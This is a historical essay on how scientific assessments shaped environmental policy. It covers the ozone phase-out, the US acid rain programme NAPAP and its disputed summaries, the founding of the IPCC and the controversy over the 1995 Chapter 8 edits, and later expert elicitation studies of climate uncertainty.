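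In 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000. Worldwide use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by nearly 95% within ten years, almost twice the reduction that the Academy's study had estimated the United States could achieve at any price. Parson attributes much of this progress to the repeated interaction of tighter controls, industry's responses and the technology panel's reviews.

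## The ten-year American acid rain programme, 1980–1991

While Robert Watson was merging the ozone assessments, the United States was running a far more expensive assessment of acid rain. Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in June 1980 through the Acid Precipitation Act, part of the same Energy Security Act that commissioned *Changing Climate*. NAPAP had ten years to find the causes and effects of acid rain and to identify ways of limiting the harm. The second task required it to judge what the research meant for policy.

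Twelve federal agencies took part, along with the directors of four national laboratories and four people appointed by the president. Five agencies supplied nearly all the money, and about 60% of it came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, lists spending for the first six budget years.

| Budget year | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
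| 1982 | 17.4 |
| 1983 | 22.3 |
| 1984 | 28.7 |
| 1985 | 64.9 |
| 1986 | 85.0 |
| 1987 | 85.7 |

The budget more than doubled in 1985 because of a political bargain. According to Riordan, a NAPAP manager, Congress had reached a stalemate over sulphur controls in 1982, and supporters of controls agreed to more research on three conditions. Opponents had to explain why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy, the research had to have a reasonable chance of narrowing the gap within five to ten years, and the government had to pay for it. *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) puts the ten-year cost at more than $550 million, compared with $16 million for Norway's earlier eight-year programme on acid rain.

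By the end of the 1985 budget year, NAPAP had spent only $6.7 million of this money on preparing assessments, about 5% of its total spending to that point. It was spending about $300,000 a year on the economic effects of acid rain, less than 0.5% of its 1985 budget. Some of its officials thought an assessment should compare the costs and benefits of different controls, while others thought it could only describe the state of the science. In 1984 the group responsible for assessments dropped "policy analysis" from its name, because the agencies wanted to leave that work to their own policy offices.

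### Two years late

NAPAP had promised to produce assessments in 1985, 1987 and 1989. Its first director, a young earth scientist, Chris Bernabo, mainly coordinated the agencies and managed by consensus. He resigned in the spring of 1985, and the agencies replaced him with J. Laurence Kulp, who had more authority. Kulp, a geochemist, had been a professor at Columbia University and then head of research at the timber company Weyerhaeuser.

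When Kulp arrived, the first assessment was complete in draft except for its executive summary. He thought it had too many gaps and assumptions, and in November 1985 he decided to rework it. The official who had coordinated the draft told GAO that NAPAP could have released it that December. Other officials were divided, and one said it was too poor to publish. Kulp then promised the new version for spring 1986, October 1986, the end of 1986 and finally June 1987. He blamed the delays on a shortage of staff and his own inexperience of government. Several colleagues added that he insisted on approving every detail. He worked with each chapter's authors separately, and the officials GAO interviewed saw no revised chapter until December 1986.

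Kulp also removed most of the economics. The 1985 draft had estimated that acid deposition caused between $0.7 billion and $6.7 billion of damage a year to buildings and other materials, and cost anglers in the Adirondack mountains between $0.7 million and $12 million a year. Reviewers had found serious faults in the formulas behind the materials estimate, so Kulp had a good reason not to print it. But he also stopped paying for economic work until scientists could measure the physical damage. NAPAP's economists objected that they needed to keep improving their methods in the meantime to be ready when the measurements arrived.

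The auditors also found that the agencies had not set up an outside committee of scientists to examine the programme's main scientific questions. The agencies had agreed to do so in 1985 but could not settle terms with the National Academy of Sciences.

### The summary of September 1987

NAPAP released its interim assessment in four volumes in September 1987. The first, the executive summary, emphasised that crops, forests and lakes would not change abruptly at current pollution levels. It said that some lakes and streams appeared to have become acid in the previous 50 years, and that further significant acidification was unlikely to happen quickly in most of the northeast. *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism*, a news story in *Science*, described the overall impression as "not much to worry about".

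The word "abrupt" suited the government's position. President Reagan and his supporters had chosen research over controls partly because they thought widespread new damage was unlikely within five to ten years, and the summary supported that assumption. Even if no sudden change was coming, a reader could still ask how much damage the acid had already done and whether cutting emissions would repair it.

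In *Canada critiques NAPAP interim assessment report*, Canada's Atmospheric Environment Service objected to five messages it found in the summary. Two of them were that the effects were neither widespread nor serious, and that too much was uncertain to decide whether controls were needed. These two are hard to reconcile, because knowing enough to show that the damage is small should also mean knowing enough to inform a decision. The service argued that the summary misrepresented the report's main chapters and ignored relevant evidence. Riordan, writing from inside the programme, confirms that the summary and the scientific chapters differed in both substance and tone. Canada's environment minister called the report "voodoo science", and James Scheuer, who chaired a House subcommittee, called it "intellectually dishonest".

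After leaving the programme, Kulp defended his conclusions in *Acid Rain*, an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* in early 1990. He argued that the lakes had already adjusted to the pollution. He said that sulphur dioxide emissions were about the same as in 1930 and that the water in the sensitive lakes was replaced several times a year, so the lakes' acidity should roughly match that of recent rain and stay the same if the rain did. He reported that crops showed no harm in experiments even at ten times the acidity of eastern rain, and that the only possible regional damage to forests was among red spruce at high altitude.

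Kulp was right about crops, since NAPAP's later reports also found no evidence of harm to them. His argument about lakes was reasonable as a forecast for constant emissions, but it also gave a reason to expect controls to work. If a lake's acidity follows the rain's, making the rain less acid should make the lake less acid, as he acknowledged. He objected mainly to the cost and haste of the proposed controls.

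### Counting damaged lakes

The interim assessment found few damaged lakes partly because it used a pH of 5 as the dividing line. At about that level a lake has no acid-neutralising capacity left, so chemists call it acidic. Kulp added that few kinds of fish can sustain a population below it. David Schindler, an ecologist at the University of Alberta, objected in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (1992) that studies in Scandinavia, Canada and the United States had already found biological damage starting at pH 6, which is a tenth as acidic as pH 5. He had run some of these studies himself.

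Kulp's article gives results from NAPAP's national lake survey for both levels, as percentages of lake area.

| Region | Below pH 5 | Below pH 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adirondacks | 2% | 10% |
| Northeast | 1% | 6% |
| Upper Midwest | 0% | 2% |
| Southern Blue Ridge | 0% | 0% |
| Mountainous West | 0% | 0% |

In the Adirondacks, 2% of lake area counts as damaged if the threshold is pH 5, and 10% if it is pH 6. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 multiplies the area counted as damaged by five there and by six in the Northeast, without any change in the measurements. Kulp noted that the 10% figure roughly matched the share of Adirondack lake area with poor fish populations, so by his own evidence pH 6 was the better guide to where fish were in trouble.

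He answered, fairly, that rain had a pH of about 5 even before industry, so many lakes in sensitive areas were naturally below pH 6. Any fixed threshold mixes up natural and man-made acidity. Schindler's team had gradually acidified an experimental lake in Ontario from pH 6.5 to 5.05, making it about 28 times as acid, and the number of species fell by 30 to 35%. A threshold of pH 5 would class that lake as undamaged and a bog lake that had always been slightly below pH 5 as damaged.

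Diatoms preserved in lake mud offered a way around this problem. A large study of Adirondack lakes found that about 40% had originally been below pH 6, which supports Kulp. It also found that most of these had become more acidic in the 20th century, which supports his critics. Schindler complained that the interim report left out such results, although the researchers had already presented them widely at scientific meetings.

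The choice of lakes mattered as well. The survey concentrated on regions with many poorly buffered lakes, which raised the percentages compared with the whole country. But it excluded lakes smaller than four hectares, and it took its main samples in late summer, so it missed the bursts of acid that melting snow can release in spring. Reporting the results by area reduced the figures further. Suppose a region has five lakes of 100 hectares, none of them acidic; ten of 10 hectares, of which four are acidic; and ten ponds of 3 hectares, of which six are acidic. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows how much the choices matter:

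- Counting every lake and pond, 10 of 25 are acidic, or 40%.
- Without the ponds, 4 of 15 are acidic, or 27%.
- By area and without the ponds, 40 of 600 hectares are acidic, or 7%.

All three figures are correct, but if a report gives only the last one, readers cannot tell that most of the region's acidic waters are small.

### A new director and a public review

Kulp resigned soon after the interim assessment appeared. According to Schindler, a NAPAP representative later withdrew the summary at a congressional hearing. Janetos, a former EPA research manager, argues in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience* that Kulp had added "personal political conclusions" to the science without peer review, and that this damaged the programme's credibility "nearly beyond repair".

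James Mahoney, a meteorologist from the engineering company Bechtel, took over NAPAP in 1988. An Oversight Review Board chaired by the economist Milton Russell now provided the outside scrutiny the programme had lacked. Specialists wrote 27 reports on the state of science and technology, separately from the assessment that would draw on them. They presented drafts at an international conference in 1990. NAPAP also invited public comments and printed scientists' criticisms in its review drafts.

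The forest researchers had already developed an unusually thorough review process of their own. According to Peterson and Shriner's *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface* (2004), 17 people reviewed the group's first major report in 1989, 14 of them from outside the programme. The researchers answered every comment in writing and noted where they had changed the text. The report was 104 pages long, and the answers took up another 60. Reviewers could therefore check how their objections had been handled, which nobody can now do for the synthesis of *Changing Climate*.

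The new reports reached different conclusions about lakes. They accepted that harm to living things starts below pH 6, and attributed about half to three-quarters of the acidic lakes and streams in the east to acid deposition. They also found that many populations of trout and smaller fish had disappeared, and predicted that lakes would recover fairly quickly if sulphur emissions fell. Schindler, a harsh critic of the programme, called the change a major improvement.

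But he thought the new summary, "Draft Assessment Highlights", again made the problem sound much smaller than the 6,000 pages of reports behind it did. He wrote that it left out the strong effects on eastern lakes and streams, and implied that soils, forests and human health were safe when the reports had either found a link with acid rain or reached no conclusion. The better review of the chapters had apparently not changed how NAPAP wrote its summary.

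This helps to explain why people disagreed about how much NAPAP's conclusions had changed. *Acid Test*, a *Reason* article sympathetic to Kulp, maintains that the 1990 findings differed little from the interim assessment, but Schindler called the final report "vastly different". The article compared the main messages, while Schindler compared the detailed science. The *Bangor Daily News* reported in *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* that both supporters and critics of steep sulphur cuts welcomed the final draft.

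### A law before the final report

NAPAP's findings document came out on 27 July 1990, too late to influence the main votes in Congress. President George H. W. Bush had proposed a new law in 1989, and the Senate and House had each passed a version by the end of May 1990. Bush signed the Clean Air Act amendments on 15 November, more than three months after the findings document came out. *Acid Test* wrongly states that the document came out long after the signing. The final Integrated Assessment appeared in 1991.

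The amendments aimed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 10 million tons a year. They capped total emissions from power stations and gave companies tradable permits, so those that could cut emissions cheaply could sell spare permits to others.

Russell, in *NAPAP*, judged the programme's influence on this law "virtually nil". He blamed poor assessment, late and ineffective communication, and politicians who wanted a law more than a full explanation of the issues. Janetos agreed that most of the atmospheric research played no significant part in the debate over tradable permits. He said this was because NAPAP followed the pollution from the chimney to the forest, and spent most of its money on the atmosphere before it had properly studied the ecological damage that worried the public.

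Oppenheimer and colleagues find somewhat more influence, arguing that NAPAP's research and some of its modelling tools affected the amendments informally, even though its reports did not. They add that for most of the decade there was little demand from policymakers for an assessment and little desire within NAPAP to produce one. David Hawkins of the Natural Resources Defense Council said on television that environmental groups had made almost no effort to follow the programme and had concentrated on getting a law passed.

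The 1985 draft might have mattered more than the later report, because it would have reached Congress when members were still arguing over whether to act at all. It was uneven, but NAPAP could have published it with the uncertainties stated and improved it in 1987 and 1989, as it had originally planned.

Edward Rubin, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, valued the science in the final assessment but found large gaps in the costs and benefits that mattered most to policymakers. The gaps are unsurprising, since Kulp had stopped paying for economic research. Better economic research would have brought its own bias, though. Janetos recalls that the models of the time could put a price on medical treatment and lost income but not on a damaged ecosystem, so known damage to lakes counted for almost nothing and unlikely effects on health looked more important. Congress kept NAPAP going and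 told it to evaluate the new controls. NAPAP first evaluated their costs and benefits in its *Biennial Report to Congress*, years after the decision to adopt them.

### The Krug dispute

Edward Krug, a soil scientist who joined NAPAP's research in 1981, thought that even cautious assessors were blaming acid rain for too much. In 1983 he and Charles Frink argued in *Science* that acid from soil and plants could matter as much as acid rain, or more. By his account, heavy logging before 1915 had made Adirondack soils less acid, so trout did well around 1900. After New York State protected the forests, the soils and lakes became acid again. If he was right, cutting sulphur emissions might do little for the lakes. He also pointed out that Florida had more acidic lakes than the Northeast, although its rain was much less acid.

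On 30 December 1990, six weeks after Bush signed the law, Krug and Mahoney both said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that acid rain was not a crisis. The reporter said that acid rain contributed to the acidity of only about 2% of the surface water in the Adirondacks. This matches the figure in Kulp's table for lake area below pH 5. With a threshold of pH 6, the figure would have been 10%.

The EPA wrote in a response that Krug had "limited scientific credibility", and William Rosenberg, a senior EPA official, told CBS in a letter that Krug was "on the fringes of environmental science". In its response, the EPA quoted unnamed scientists who had reviewed a long assessment by Krug, funded by the Department of Energy. The assessment had already passed peer review and was published in 1989. According to Reason, the EPA arranged the extra review in secret and chose only reviewers who disagreed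 with Krug. Keith Eshleman, who summarised their comments, called Krug's work "theoretically implausible and inconsistent with empirical observations".

Rosenberg apologised to Krug in April 1991. His spokesman said that Rosenberg had signed the letter without reading it carefully, and that the agency respected Krug but disagreed with his conclusions. Krug believed that the EPA had denied him grants and a job because of his views. The magazine offers only circumstantial evidence for this and tells the story largely from his side.

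The diatom studies are strong evidence against Krug's explanation for the Adirondacks, because the lakes turned acid at times that fit acid deposition better than changes in land use. He was right that some lakes are naturally acid, and Mahoney said on the same broadcast that this was true of many in Florida. But *Acid Test* goes too far in claiming that Krug's theories had become the scientific consensus by 1990. In June 1990 the same magazine, *Reason*, had reported in *No Pap* that NAPAP blamed industrial pollution for most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams. With that evidence available, the EPA had no need to attack Krug's reputation.

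### What the money bought

Russell called NAPAP "a long-term scientific success and a short-term policy disappointment". He thought future programmes should give assessment the same priority as research, and treat research as a way to help decision-makers rather than as the final product. Schindler thought less of the science, which he considered "a mediocre return for a large amount of investment". He praised the diatom research and the lake survey but found no real breakthrough, and noted that NAPAP's expensive computer model of the atmosphere had added little to what an Academy committee had concluded in 1983.

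Both men had reasons to be partial. Russell had chaired the board that oversaw NAPAP's last years, and Schindler was a rival researcher who had failed to get NAPAP money for American scientists to join his experiments. Even so, Schindler's cost comparison is hard to dismiss. His group spent less than $50,000 building an experiment to acidify a wetland and less than $100,000 a year running it for nine years. NAPAP started a similar experiment in 1988 with a budget of several million dollars and cancelled it within months. Schindler thought a few ten-year studies, begun early, would have shown how fast lakes were changing, which the survey's single round of samples could not.

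The survey became more useful with time, because researchers could compare later measurements with it. Peterson and Shriner report that sulphur deposition in rain and snow fell greatly over a wide area after the 1990 amendments. Schindler had expected lakes to recover faster than NAPAP's models predicted. More than a decade later, Janetos found that recovery had been much slower than originally thought, partly because the law had done much less about nitrogen.

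## From appointed climate advisers to the IPCC, 1985–1995

In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, to assess greenhouse gases. WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) ran the conference and chose the participants. Franz's *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (1997) says the two UN agencies mostly picked government scientists, while ICSU mostly picked academics. All 89 attended in a personal capacity, and the organisers asked them to set aside their countries' policies.

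The participants had a long background report, begun in Stockholm in 1982, and spent one day on the science. Their chairman, James Bruce of Canada, remembered very little dissent. The participants kept Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide. They added that methane, nitrous oxide, CFCs and other gases were already almost as important as carbon dioxide, so the combined effect of all the gases could equal that of doubled carbon dioxide as early as 2030.

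Franz compared these findings with earlier assessments and found little new science. *Changing Climate*, for instance, had already discussed the other gases. But the advice was new, since participants at the 1980 Villach meeting had recommended only research. This time the participants wrote that governments could no longer assume the future climate would resemble the past when planning dams, farms and coastal defences. They thought energy policy could greatly affect the warming, and they asked the sponsors to set up a task force and, if necessary, to start considering a treaty.

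Franz gives several reasons for the change. The nearer date meant that people at the meeting, or their children, might live through the warming. The group also included engineers and biologists who had to use forecasts in practice. An official from Alberta had already asked Bruce whether the province was "throwing good money after bad" by rescuing farms from drought. And governments had signed the ozone convention seven months earlier, which made a climate treaty look possible. Thomas Malone, an American scientist who had urged caution before Congress in 1984, told the meeting that he had changed his mind and wanted work on a convention to begin.

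No government had to approve what the participants wrote, so they could also speak freely, but no government was committed to what they wrote. The conference still attracted political attention. According to the National Academies committee, the US Senate took up the subject only after Villach, and in 1987 Congress authorised the EPA and the State Department to develop climate policy.

### Six advisers without a budget

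In July 1986 the three sponsors created the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Each nominated two of its six members, all eminent scientists, including Bert Bolin and the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe. Bolin later said that the group had "no money and no muscle" (Agrawala, 1997, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*). It had no specific list of questions to answer and did not have to report even to its sponsors' governing bodies. One observer compared the members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. Pearce and Mahony (2023) also describe the group as underfunded and arguably too distant from policymaking to be effective.

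One member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from an American foundation for two workshops in 1987, in Villach and in Bellagio, Italy. The participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto went further and called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Agrawala objects that the scientific basis for a single limit covering every ecosystem and economy was still questionable ten years later. He adds that how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement, which scientists are not specially qualified to make.

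### An American compromise

After Villach, UNEP director Mostafa Tolba wanted to repeat his success with the ozone convention and wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz urging action. American agencies disagreed about how to respond. The Department of Energy argued that the Villach report could not justify a treaty because it was "not prepared by government officials". Agrawala suspects that the department also resented the report as a rival to its own climate assessment, which had competed for the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and feared expensive controls. The EPA and the State Department favoured a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first.

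The agencies agreed to propose an intergovernmental assessment. This gave the Department of Energy its official experts and the White House more time, while the EPA and the State Department got a process that might bring other countries into a treaty. American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling climate negotiations as he had controlled the ozone talks, so they proposed that WMO and UNEP run the new body together. Other governments also wanted a say in the assessment, because limits on fossil fuels would affect whole economies.

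The IPCC dates back to June 1987, when WMO's executive council asked for an intergovernmental body. Some accounts wrongly trace it to the Toronto conference and the hot American summer of 1988. The panel first met in November 1988 and elected Bolin as its chairman. It had three working groups, on science, impacts and possible responses, led respectively by Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. This broad scope owed something to CIAP, the supersonic aircraft study of the 1970s. N. Sundararaman, the WMO official who became the IPCC's secretary, had begun his career on CIAP and wanted the new panel to cover as much ground.

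### Who wrote and who reviewed

Governments and international and private organisations nominated experts, and the chairs of the working groups made the final choice of authors. Governments were more likely to trust a report if they had helped to choose its authors, but nomination also gave them some control over who took part. *Origin and Design*, a chapter on the panel's beginnings, describes its intergovernmental status as a direct channel of influence for policymakers. Carr and Rubenstein, in *Challenges to Authority*, cite the political scientist Peter Haas, who thinks governments designed the panel to keep science "on a tight leash", but they also cite research that found that national governments lost influence as more countries joined. Agrawala suggests that no one government took over because the founders wanted such different things that they all had to accept an independent scientist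 as chairman.

The founders had planned a small core membership, but soon dropped the idea. Bolin argued that many developing countries would not trust an assessment their own people had taken no part in. The number of non-OECD countries at the panel's full sessions rose from 14 in 1988 to 98 in 1995, helped by travel grants that took up almost half of the panel's annual budget. But wider attendance could not fill the gaps in research, and the second report still drew general conclusions about impacts from data on a few rich countries.

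Review was informal at first. It became stricter after 1990, when treaty negotiations began and industry lobbyists started to follow the panel closely.

| | First report, 1990 | Rules of June 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Science chapters | Outside experts reviewed them, much as for a journal | Experts review first, then governments and the same experts |
| Impact chapters | Outside review widened after the panel's officers intervened | As above |
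| Response chapters | No review required | As above |
| Summaries | Governments approved them | Governments approve them line by line |
| Developing countries | No required number of authors | At least one lead author for each chapter |

The new rules brought far more scrutiny than a journal could provide. About 700 experts from 58 countries reviewed the 1995 chapters on impacts. But review on this scale was open to abuse. American industry groups sent identical comments as individual experts, as private organisations and as part of the US government's review, which made a minority view look more common than it was. Reviewers who agreed with a passage rarely said so, and authors could end up changing it to satisfy a few critics.

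Authors could also ignore criticism. In one chapter of the 1995 report on economics, the authors valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones, so a calculation of damages would count ten deaths in a developing country the same as one in a rich country. Governments did not approve the report in July 1995, and Agrawala thinks closer supervision of how the authors handled reviewers' comments could have prevented this.

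All this review took time. In 1994 the chairman of the treaty negotiations complained publicly that the panel had postponed a workshop from April to October, so its results would not be ready for his August session. The panel responded to such complaints by writing shorter reports on specific questions.

### Approval line by line

Government delegates had to agree on every line of each working group's summary, the part that most people would read. They only had to "accept" the chapters, which meant trusting the authors to have produced a balanced account after proper review. Scientists therefore kept control of the detailed evidence.

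Delegates used this power to shift the emphasis. Small island states wanted stronger warnings, and oil producers wanted more about uncertainty. Developing countries stressed past emissions, which came mostly from rich countries, while rich countries stressed future ones. Each side could support its wording with true statements. A British diplomat recalled that the 1990 session in Sundsvall, Sweden, ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates at the front of the hall shouting at each other.

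Because one or two governments could block a sentence, the approved text was often vague and full of qualifications. Agrawala, who had worked for the panel, still considers this text more scientifically defensible than the Bellagio targets. Approval also made it harder for governments to disown the result. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, said that countries would "definitely not" have reached agreement without the IPCC. He had reason to favor the panel, because he had also led its committee on developing countries. Agrawala suggests replacing unanimity with approval by a large majority, which would keep most governments' support without giving each of them a veto.

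### What the 1990 report left open

The science group's summary went through scientific review before governments saw it. The lead authors discussed a first draft in Edinburgh in February, then sent a second draft to the same wide range of reviewers who reviewed the chapters (IPCC 1990). The executive summary of the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* sorted the findings by how confident the authors were in them.

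| Level of confidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Certain | Human emissions are substantially increasing the greenhouse gases in the air |
| Calculated with confidence | Holding carbon dioxide at its current level would require an immediate cut of more than 60% in emissions |
| Predicted from models | Without controls, the world will warm by about 0.3°C per decade in the next century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C |
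| Judgement | Clear detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect from observations is unlikely for a decade or more |

Readers who distrusted climate models could reject the prediction and still accept the first two findings, which they could not do with Charney's single range.

The authors were equally open that they could not yet tell how much of the observed warming humans had caused. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, roughly what models predicted but also within the range of natural variation. The warming might be mostly natural, or natural cooling might have hidden part of a larger human effect. By saying that an answer was probably at least ten years away, they also warned governments that waiting for it would mean a long delay.

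IPCC (2007) judged that most of the 1990 conclusions remained valid. The main scientific omission it identified was the climate effects of dust and of particles from burning vegetation.

### Looking for a fingerprint

The second report still had to address detection and attribution. Detection means showing that a change is too large to be natural variation, while attribution means identifying its cause and ruling out other plausible ones (Physics Today, 1996). A rising global average temperature is weak evidence for attribution because many causes could produce it. Researchers therefore looked for a "fingerprint", the pattern of warming and cooling that a particular cause should leave in different parts of the atmosphere.

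A brighter sun would warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere. Sulphate particles, which come from the same emissions as acid rain, reflect sunlight and cool mainly the northern hemisphere. Researchers ran a model with each cause or combination of causes and measured how closely the resulting pattern matched observations. In this simplified example with invented numbers, we multiply each prediction by the observed change in the same region and add the results.

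| | Lower air, north | Lower air, south | Stratosphere | Match with observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed change | +1 | +1 | −2 | |
| Greenhouse gases and sulphates | +1 | +2 | −3 | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 |
| Brighter sun | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

The pattern expected from the sun fits the observed warming near the ground, but its mismatch in the stratosphere cancels this out. Real studies used many more locations and adjusted for the size of each pattern. They also checked whether the match improved over time, as it should if growing emissions were the cause.

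Models that included only carbon dioxide had fitted observations poorly. They implied about 1°C of warming over the century, twice the observed amount, with the north warming faster than the south. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, acknowledge that critics were right about this. The fit improved greatly when modellers added sulphates, and grew stronger over time. Edwards and Schneider put the chance that the pattern was random at about 10%.

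That figure depended on knowing how much the climate varies naturally over a century. Reliable thermometer records were hardly longer than that, so researchers had to use models and indirect evidence such as tree rings and ice cores. Stratospheric cooling was also an imperfect test, because ozone loss had caused some of it.

### Three days in Madrid

Benjamin Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led the writing of Chapter 8, on detection and attribution. In July 1995 he presented the new results to about 70 scientists in Asheville, North Carolina. Perhaps a quarter of them knew the subject in depth, according to Edwards and Schneider, but the rest could judge whether he answered objections properly. About a dozen stayed nearly three hours after dinner to work on the last paragraph of the summary's section on detection.

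Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid from 27 to 29 November to approve the summary and accept the chapters. Several oil-producing and developing countries objected to Chapter 8, and Kenya's delegate proposed dropping it. The chairman put the critics in a drafting group with about six of the chapter's authors, and the group worked for most of a day. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist in the group, recalled that the Kenyan delegate, who had scientific training, questioned him about models and statistics. Saudi Arabia, which had led the opposition, sent nobody to the group. When its delegates objected again to the revised text, the Kenyan delegate told the meeting that he had attended the discussion and now supported the chapter.

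The approved heading in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* was "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". This was the panel's first agreed statement that people were probably affecting the climate. It fell well short of the clear detection that the panel's 1990 report had described as at least a decade away, and about three-quarters of the key paragraph consisted of qualifications. Even the published version of Chapter 8 stated that few would claim "completely unambiguous" attribution.

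### The edits to Chapter 8

After Madrid, Santer spent two days in a hotel room in England going through comments received since the draft of 9 October and revising the chapter. He told Physics Today that he delivered the changes before the full IPCC met in Rome on 11 December. The printed chapter came out the following May.

The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for the energy industry, compared the two versions in *The IPCC* (1996). It listed the deletion of the whole concluding summary, including a sentence saying that no study had yet "positively attributed" any of the observed change to human causes. The October draft's answer to when scientists would identify a human effect, "We do not know", was also gone. Santer (1996) wrote in an email of 3 June that the coalition had distributed its analysis widely to the press and that two newspapers had already used it.

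On 12 June the Wall Street Journal published *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz, 1996). Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank. He wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He counted more than 15 changed or deleted sections and argued that nothing in the IPCC's rules allowed changes after acceptance. Seitz had not been in Madrid and had not contacted Santer or the panel's officers.

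Santer and 40 other scientists replied that the rules required authors to respond to comments, including those made in Madrid. They had removed the concluding summary because no other chapter had one. About a fifth of the chapter still dealt with uncertainties, and its main conclusion was the same as in October. Bolin and the science group's two chairmen added that delegates had accepted the chapters on condition that the authors revised them. They quoted the US government's own review comments, which had asked that authors "be prevailed upon to modify their text" after the discussion. The newspaper cut the names of Santer's 40 co-signatories and more than half of Bolin's letter. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), from the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, an American association of atmospheric research universities, reprinted both letters in full.

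### Broken rules or unclear ones

Edwards and Schneider checked the accusation against the written rules and found that they neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. Delegates could not alter an approved summary, but nobody had defined when an accepted chapter became final. Seitz was therefore wrong that the authors had broken a rule, and Santer's group overstated its case by saying the rules clearly required the edits. Schneider took part in the Madrid negotiations, so he was not neutral, but this makes his admission that the rules were flawed more persuasive.

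The evidence that Santer had permission is strong. No member country supported the complaint, and the coalition itself acknowledged that John Houghton, one of the science group's chairmen, had announced that the authors would make the chapter conform to the summary. The coalition objected that he announced this after midnight, when most delegates had left and the building was about to close. That is a fair criticism of how the meeting ended, but Houghton's announcement contradicts any suggestion that Santer acted on his own.

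The effect of the edits is harder to judge. One sentence Seitz quoted, about studies that had failed to show clear evidence of a greenhouse effect, originally referred only to studies that left out sulphates. The coalition had given this context, but Seitz omitted it. The deleted sentence about positive attribution was a more general warning, and removing it made the chapter sound somewhat more confident. *Nature* rejected most of the coalition's case in an editorial, but said the revision might have caused "a subtle shift" towards the report's broad conclusions. S. Fred Singer, the dissenter on the White House acid rain panel, asked why a chapter should conform to its summary and not the other way round. This was a good question because the summary's authority depended on the chapters. Making the two consistent was defensible if discussion in Madrid had exposed unclear wording, but readers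 had no published list of changes to check this against.

Edwards and Schneider wanted clearer rules but doubted that another round of approval would improve the science. In 1989, the NAPAP forest report had offered a simpler remedy, a published answer to every reviewer. IPCC authors must now respond to all review comments too, according to *Peer Review* (2022).

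## How researchers measured disagreement and judged the assessments, 1995–2021

In October 1995, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University and David Keith published the separate opinions of 16 climate scientists. They had used expert elicitation, a structured interview in which each expert gives his or her own probabilities. The scientists did not have to agree on a text, so readers could see how much their views differed. A month later, delegates in Madrid argued over one sentence about human influence on the climate.

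### Sixteen interviews

The 16 were leading American climate scientists, but they were not a representative sample of the profession. Morgan explains in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that he and his colleagues use their own judgement and their reading of the literature to choose people who between them hold all the major views in a field. If 15 of the 16 gave similar answers, that would not mean that 94% of climate scientists agreed.

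Morgan (2003) reports in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* that preparing such a study takes several months and each interview takes several hours. Much of the effort goes into countering overconfidence, because experts, like everyone else, tend to give ranges that are too narrow. For more than two decades, even the error ranges on physicists' recommended values for the speed of light did not include the best value known today.

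People who start from a best guess usually stay too close to it, so the interviewer asks for the extremes first. Morgan's teaching example is a colleague's drive to the airport in normal traffic. The colleague puts the maximum at 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and he raises the maximum to 65. The interviewer then asks for the probability of various times in between, and finally for the best estimate.

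Morgan often brought a junior colleague who had just reviewed the literature and could point out when an answer conflicted with some group's results. Occasionally the expert had forgotten those results and changed the answer. More often the expert knew them and explained why he or she distrusted that group's instruments, an explanation rarely included in consensus reports.

The results appear in *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft guide that Morgan led for the US Climate Change Science Program. All but one of the experts broadly agreed about climate sensitivity, and the other expected far less warming. They disagreed much more about how the temperature difference between the equator and the poles would change, although the two questions are closely related.

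Charney's range was therefore a fair summary of what most of these experts believed about climate sensitivity, though it did not reflect the dissenter's view. It was a poor guide to how much they agreed about the rest of the climate system. Anchoring may explain part of their agreement about sensitivity, but the interviews could not separate its effect from that of good evidence.

### Wider ranges than the IPCC's

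Later interviews gave clearer signs that agreed ranges were too narrow. In 2005 Morgan's group asked 24 experts how strongly aerosols, the fine particles that mostly cool the climate, were affecting the Earth's energy balance. Thirteen of them gave ranges that extended clearly below the 90% range the IPCC published in 2007, and seven gave ranges that extended above it. The IPCC had two more years of research to draw on, which could justify some narrowing.

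In 2010 Morgan, Keith and two colleagues published interviews with 14 experts on climate sensitivity. The IPCC's "likely" range was then 2 to 4.5°C, with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. If the remaining probability is split equally between lower and higher values, values above 4.5°C get at most 17%. Ten of the 14 experts gave them more than 17%. But in 2021 the IPCC lowered the top of its likely range to 4°C, so the experts may have given high values too much probability. A wider range would have reflected their beliefs more faithfully, but it would not necessarily have been more accurate.

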